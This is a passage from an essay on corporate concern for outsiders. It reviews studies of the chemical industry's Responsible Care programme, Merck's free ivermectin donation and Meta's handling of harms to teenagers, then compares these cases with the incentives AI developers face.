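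Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, but after the program began, non-members started improving faster while members continued at their old pace.

From the start, members were also bigger, better known and dirtier for their size and line of business than non-members. If companies joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, their slow progress might have nothing to do with the programme. A later study dealt with this by looking at a company's other plants. For example, if strict local rules force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but those rules don't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. The study can then use the Louisiana plant's emissions to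 help estimate the effect of membership itself.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to undoing between three and four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found increases of 7 to 9% in only some of its tests. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

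The same researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership cut accidents by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction, 0.66 per 100 plants, which still avoided $180 million a year in losses.

The contrast is some of the best evidence on how companies behave when they share the harm they cause. An explosion kills a company's workers and wrecks its equipment, while routine pollution mostly drifts off site. Under the same programme, the same companies seem to have reduced the harm that would have hit them too, but not the harm that fell mainly on their neighbours. Accidents are also much more visible than slow emissions, so publicity may explain part of the difference. Either explanation is a bad sign for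 people who would be harmed far away and with little publicity.

From 2005, the association required outside certifiers to check its members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers audited management systems, and a company with an excellent system for managing pollution can still emit a lot of it.

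Some evidence favours the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports later research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. The programme also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that one company's accident did less damage to the share prices of others once the programme existed. Companies had wanted this protection after Bhopal, and they got it whether or not the air became cleaner for people living nearby.

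The federal inventory didn't list PFOA in those years, so none of these studies could have detected DuPont's most harmful emissions.

### Merck's free drug

The most famous case on the other side concerns river blindness, a disease that black flies spread along African rivers. The flies carry a worm whose microscopic offspring cause severe itching and sometimes blindness. In 1978 about 18 million people had the parasite and 340,000 were blind. Nearly all of those infected were too poor to buy medicine.

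That year William Campbell, a parasite researcher at the drug company Merck, suggested to his head of research, Roy Vagelos, that ivermectin, a new drug for livestock, might also work against river blindness. Weiss and Bollier's *Merck & Company, Inc* describes what Vagelos had to weigh. Testing the drug in people would cost millions of dollars with no prospect of a return. This was still much less than the usual $200 million for a new medicine, because Merck had already developed the drug for animals. If it harmed anyone, sales of the valuable veterinary version could suffer. But Vagelos also wondered how refusing would affect the morale of scientists who had joined Merck to relieve suffering.

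He let the work go ahead. Another Merck scientist, Mohammed Aziz, had seen the disease in Africa while working for the World Health Organization, and led the first human trial in Senegal in 1981. One tablet a year was enough to stop the disease getting worse.

Merck looked for someone to pay for the drug before it decided to give it away. Vagelos told Penn Today that he spent about a year looking. Merck's marketing staff told him that patients couldn't afford even five cents a tablet. African governments had deadlier diseases to worry about. President Reagan's chief of staff loved the idea of buying the drug at cost, but his aide told Vagelos afterwards that there was no money. In October 1987, Merck announced that it would supply the drug free to everyone who needed it, for as long as they needed it.

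Vagelos gave two reasons for the decision. He thought it would be very bad for a company dedicated to health, and for scientists in general, if such a good drug never reached its patients. He also said it delighted Merck's scientists and "helped our recruiting forever," which alone made it "worth whatever the cost is".

Merck's donations cost it much less than their stated value. *The Contributions of Onchocerciasis Control and Elimination Programs* reports that Merck values each tablet at $1.50, which would make its gifts over twenty years worth more than $2 billion. But Merck didn't lose $1.50 in sales on each tablet, because its patients couldn't have paid five cents. It only had to pay to make and ship the drug. Edmans, in *Grow the Pie*, puts the expected cost at $2 million to set up distribution and $20 million a year after that. Merck's net income was already $307 million in 1978.

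The benefits were far larger than the cost. Sturchio (2001) writes in *The case of ivermectin* that the campaign against the disease had by then prevented more than 600,000 cases of blindness. Sturchio was a Merck executive, and insecticide spraying and thousands of local health workers deserve some of the credit. Still, $20 million a year for 14 years comes to about $470 per case prevented. If a stranger's sight is worth even $10,000, a concern weight of 0.05 would have justified the programme. It has since grown to reach over 300 million people a year, including people with a second parasitic disease, according to *Implications of global health funding patterns*.

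Merck's decision meets the three conditions for evidence of concern: the patients were outsiders, no law required the gift, and it cost the company a meaningful amount of money. But Merck had not caused river blindness, and giving something away is easier to be proud of than stopping something harmful. Merck also gained loyal scientists and good publicity, which offset part of the cost. Campbell shared a Nobel Prize in 2015 for the discovery. The case shows that a large company can act generously toward people who will never be its customers when the cost is modest and its most valued staff are pushing for it.

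### Meta and teenagers

Teenagers on Instagram are only partly outsiders. They use the product and can stop, but the customers who pay its owner, Meta, are advertisers. A company that neglects its own young users will probably do no better by people who don't use its product and so can't leave it.

Meta's researchers warned the company about possible harm. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager. A 2019 slide read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that many teenagers in the same research said Instagram helped them with other problems. That objection is reasonable, and people's reports of how an app makes them feel are weak evidence of its effects.

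Some staff wanted Meta to act on the evidence it had. According to a complaint Massachusetts filed in 2023, they asked for a permanent ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and Mark Zuckerberg overruled them in 2020. He cited demand for the filters and a lack of data showing that they did harm. In 2021 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, asked for dozens more staff to work on users' wellbeing and didn't get them. That October, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, wrote to Zuckerberg about a survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within the past week.

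Meta also stopped some research. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, American school districts described a 2020 project in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts say Meta buried the result, while Meta says the method was flawed. If it was, Meta could have run a better study, as DuPont could have in 1991.

Meta's managers did make some changes. They paused their plan for a children's version of Instagram within weeks of Haugen's leak, and in 2024, after dozens of states had sued, they began moving teenagers into accounts that are private by default.

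In March 2026 juries began to find against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million, most of it from Meta. Meta disputed both verdicts, and thousands of similar claims were awaiting trial. The New Mexico penalty is less than Meta's average daily revenue, so the verdicts will matter mainly if many more follow.

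### Comparing the cases

| Case | Delay before consequences | Visibility of the people affected | Cost of the better choice | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 21 to 33 years for the large payments | Low: neighbours fell ill slowly and didn't know why | $18.8 million | Very weak until the 2000s |
| Responsible Care | Immediate for accidents, years for pollution | High for accidents, low for pollution | Varied by plant | No sanctions; certifiers from 2005 |
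| Merck | Praise and better recruiting soon followed | High to the scientists, one of whom had seen the disease in Africa | About $20 million a year | None |
| Meta | About seven years from the 2019 research to the first verdicts | High in surveys, but the cause of the harm was disputed | Some use by teenagers, plus more staff | Weak until the leak and lawsuits |

The cost of doing better explains surprisingly little about whether companies do it. DuPont refused to install an incinerator that would have cost less than 2% of the Teflon profits it would have let the company keep. Merck agreed to a donation that was expected to cost more in a single year than the incinerator would have over its whole life. A concern weight of roughly 0.05 would have justified either expense.

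One likely reason is that Merck could publicize its decision. Installing an incinerator would have won DuPont no public credit, because nobody outside the company knew it was needed, and it might have drawn regulators' attention. An AI company that removes a dangerous ability from a model faces the same problem, because it can tell the public only by explaining what the model could do.

The companies also gave their scientists different amounts of power. At Merck, the head of research made the decision, and the scientists who wanted to help reported to him. At DuPont, the doctors and toxicologists advised business managers, who overruled them. Meta's researchers were in a similar position. Scientists at all three companies seem to have identified the problem early, so who can delay a release at an AI company may matter more to outsiders than how many safety researchers it employs.

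Visibility matters partly because it determines who can complain. Nursing homes treated residents better when relatives visited, and DuPont took more care with workers whose babies it was monitoring than with families drinking contaminated tap water. Outside enforcement could protect people who can't complain, but only if the enforcer measures the harm directly. Certifiers who checked chemical companies' paperwork had no apparent effect, whereas blood tests of DuPont's neighbours led to a $670 million settlement.

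### What scandals leave out

Scandals are a biased sample of how companies behave. Suppose 100 companies each discover that a product is hurting strangers. Eighty fix it, 20 carry on, and four of those 20 get caught. The public hears about those four but not the 80 that fixed the problem, so people who generalise from scandals will conclude that companies never care. It would also be a mistake to assume that the other 96 all behaved well, because 16 of them carried on without getting caught. The 11,000 late reports to the American regulator suggest that such companies can be numerous.

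The Merck case is biased in the other direction. Business schools teach it because it was so unusual, and Vagelos said about a decade later that he knew of no other drug company that had tried to copy it. Several companies have since made large donations, including GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson. The Responsible Care studies deserve the most weight as evidence of typical behaviour because they include thousands of plants that never made the news. They give little reason to think a voluntary promise protects people living nearby.

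### How AI companies differ

Some features of AI companies should make them behave better than DuPont did. DuPont's plant was one of the largest employers in its area, and one employee later admitted, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." AI researchers can usually find another job within weeks, which should make it easier for them to report a danger, and one report to a regulator was enough to start 3M's withdrawal. Outside groups can also test a public AI model, while hardly anyone outside DuPont and 3M had heard of PFOA.

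Competition makes restraint harder in AI. Teflon was DuPont's own trademark, and no rival would have started polluting the same river if DuPont had stopped. Its managers couldn't argue that someone else would cause the same harm anyway, and they still chose not to pay for the incinerator. AI developers can make that argument, and restraint may also cost them far more than 2% of a product's profits, especially if it means falling behind competitors.

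The victims may also have worse access to courts. DuPont's neighbours lived in the same country as the company, and its legal system let them demand the company's emails. If an AI-assisted attack cut off power in a distant country, people there would have to find out which model the attackers used and then persuade a court to hear them.

The threat of a penalty could deter AI developers more or less than it deterred DuPont, depending partly on how quickly the harm appears. A blackout happens at once, so a penalty might follow within a few years. At DuPont's interest rate, a $1 billion penalty five years away would have been equivalent to paying $627 million immediately, compared with $46 million for one 33 years away. Unemployment and repression build up more slowly, as cancer does. Some AI developers also expect their technology to transform the world within a decade, and a founder who believes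 that may give very little thought to a lawsuit in the 2050s, even one that would bankrupt the company.
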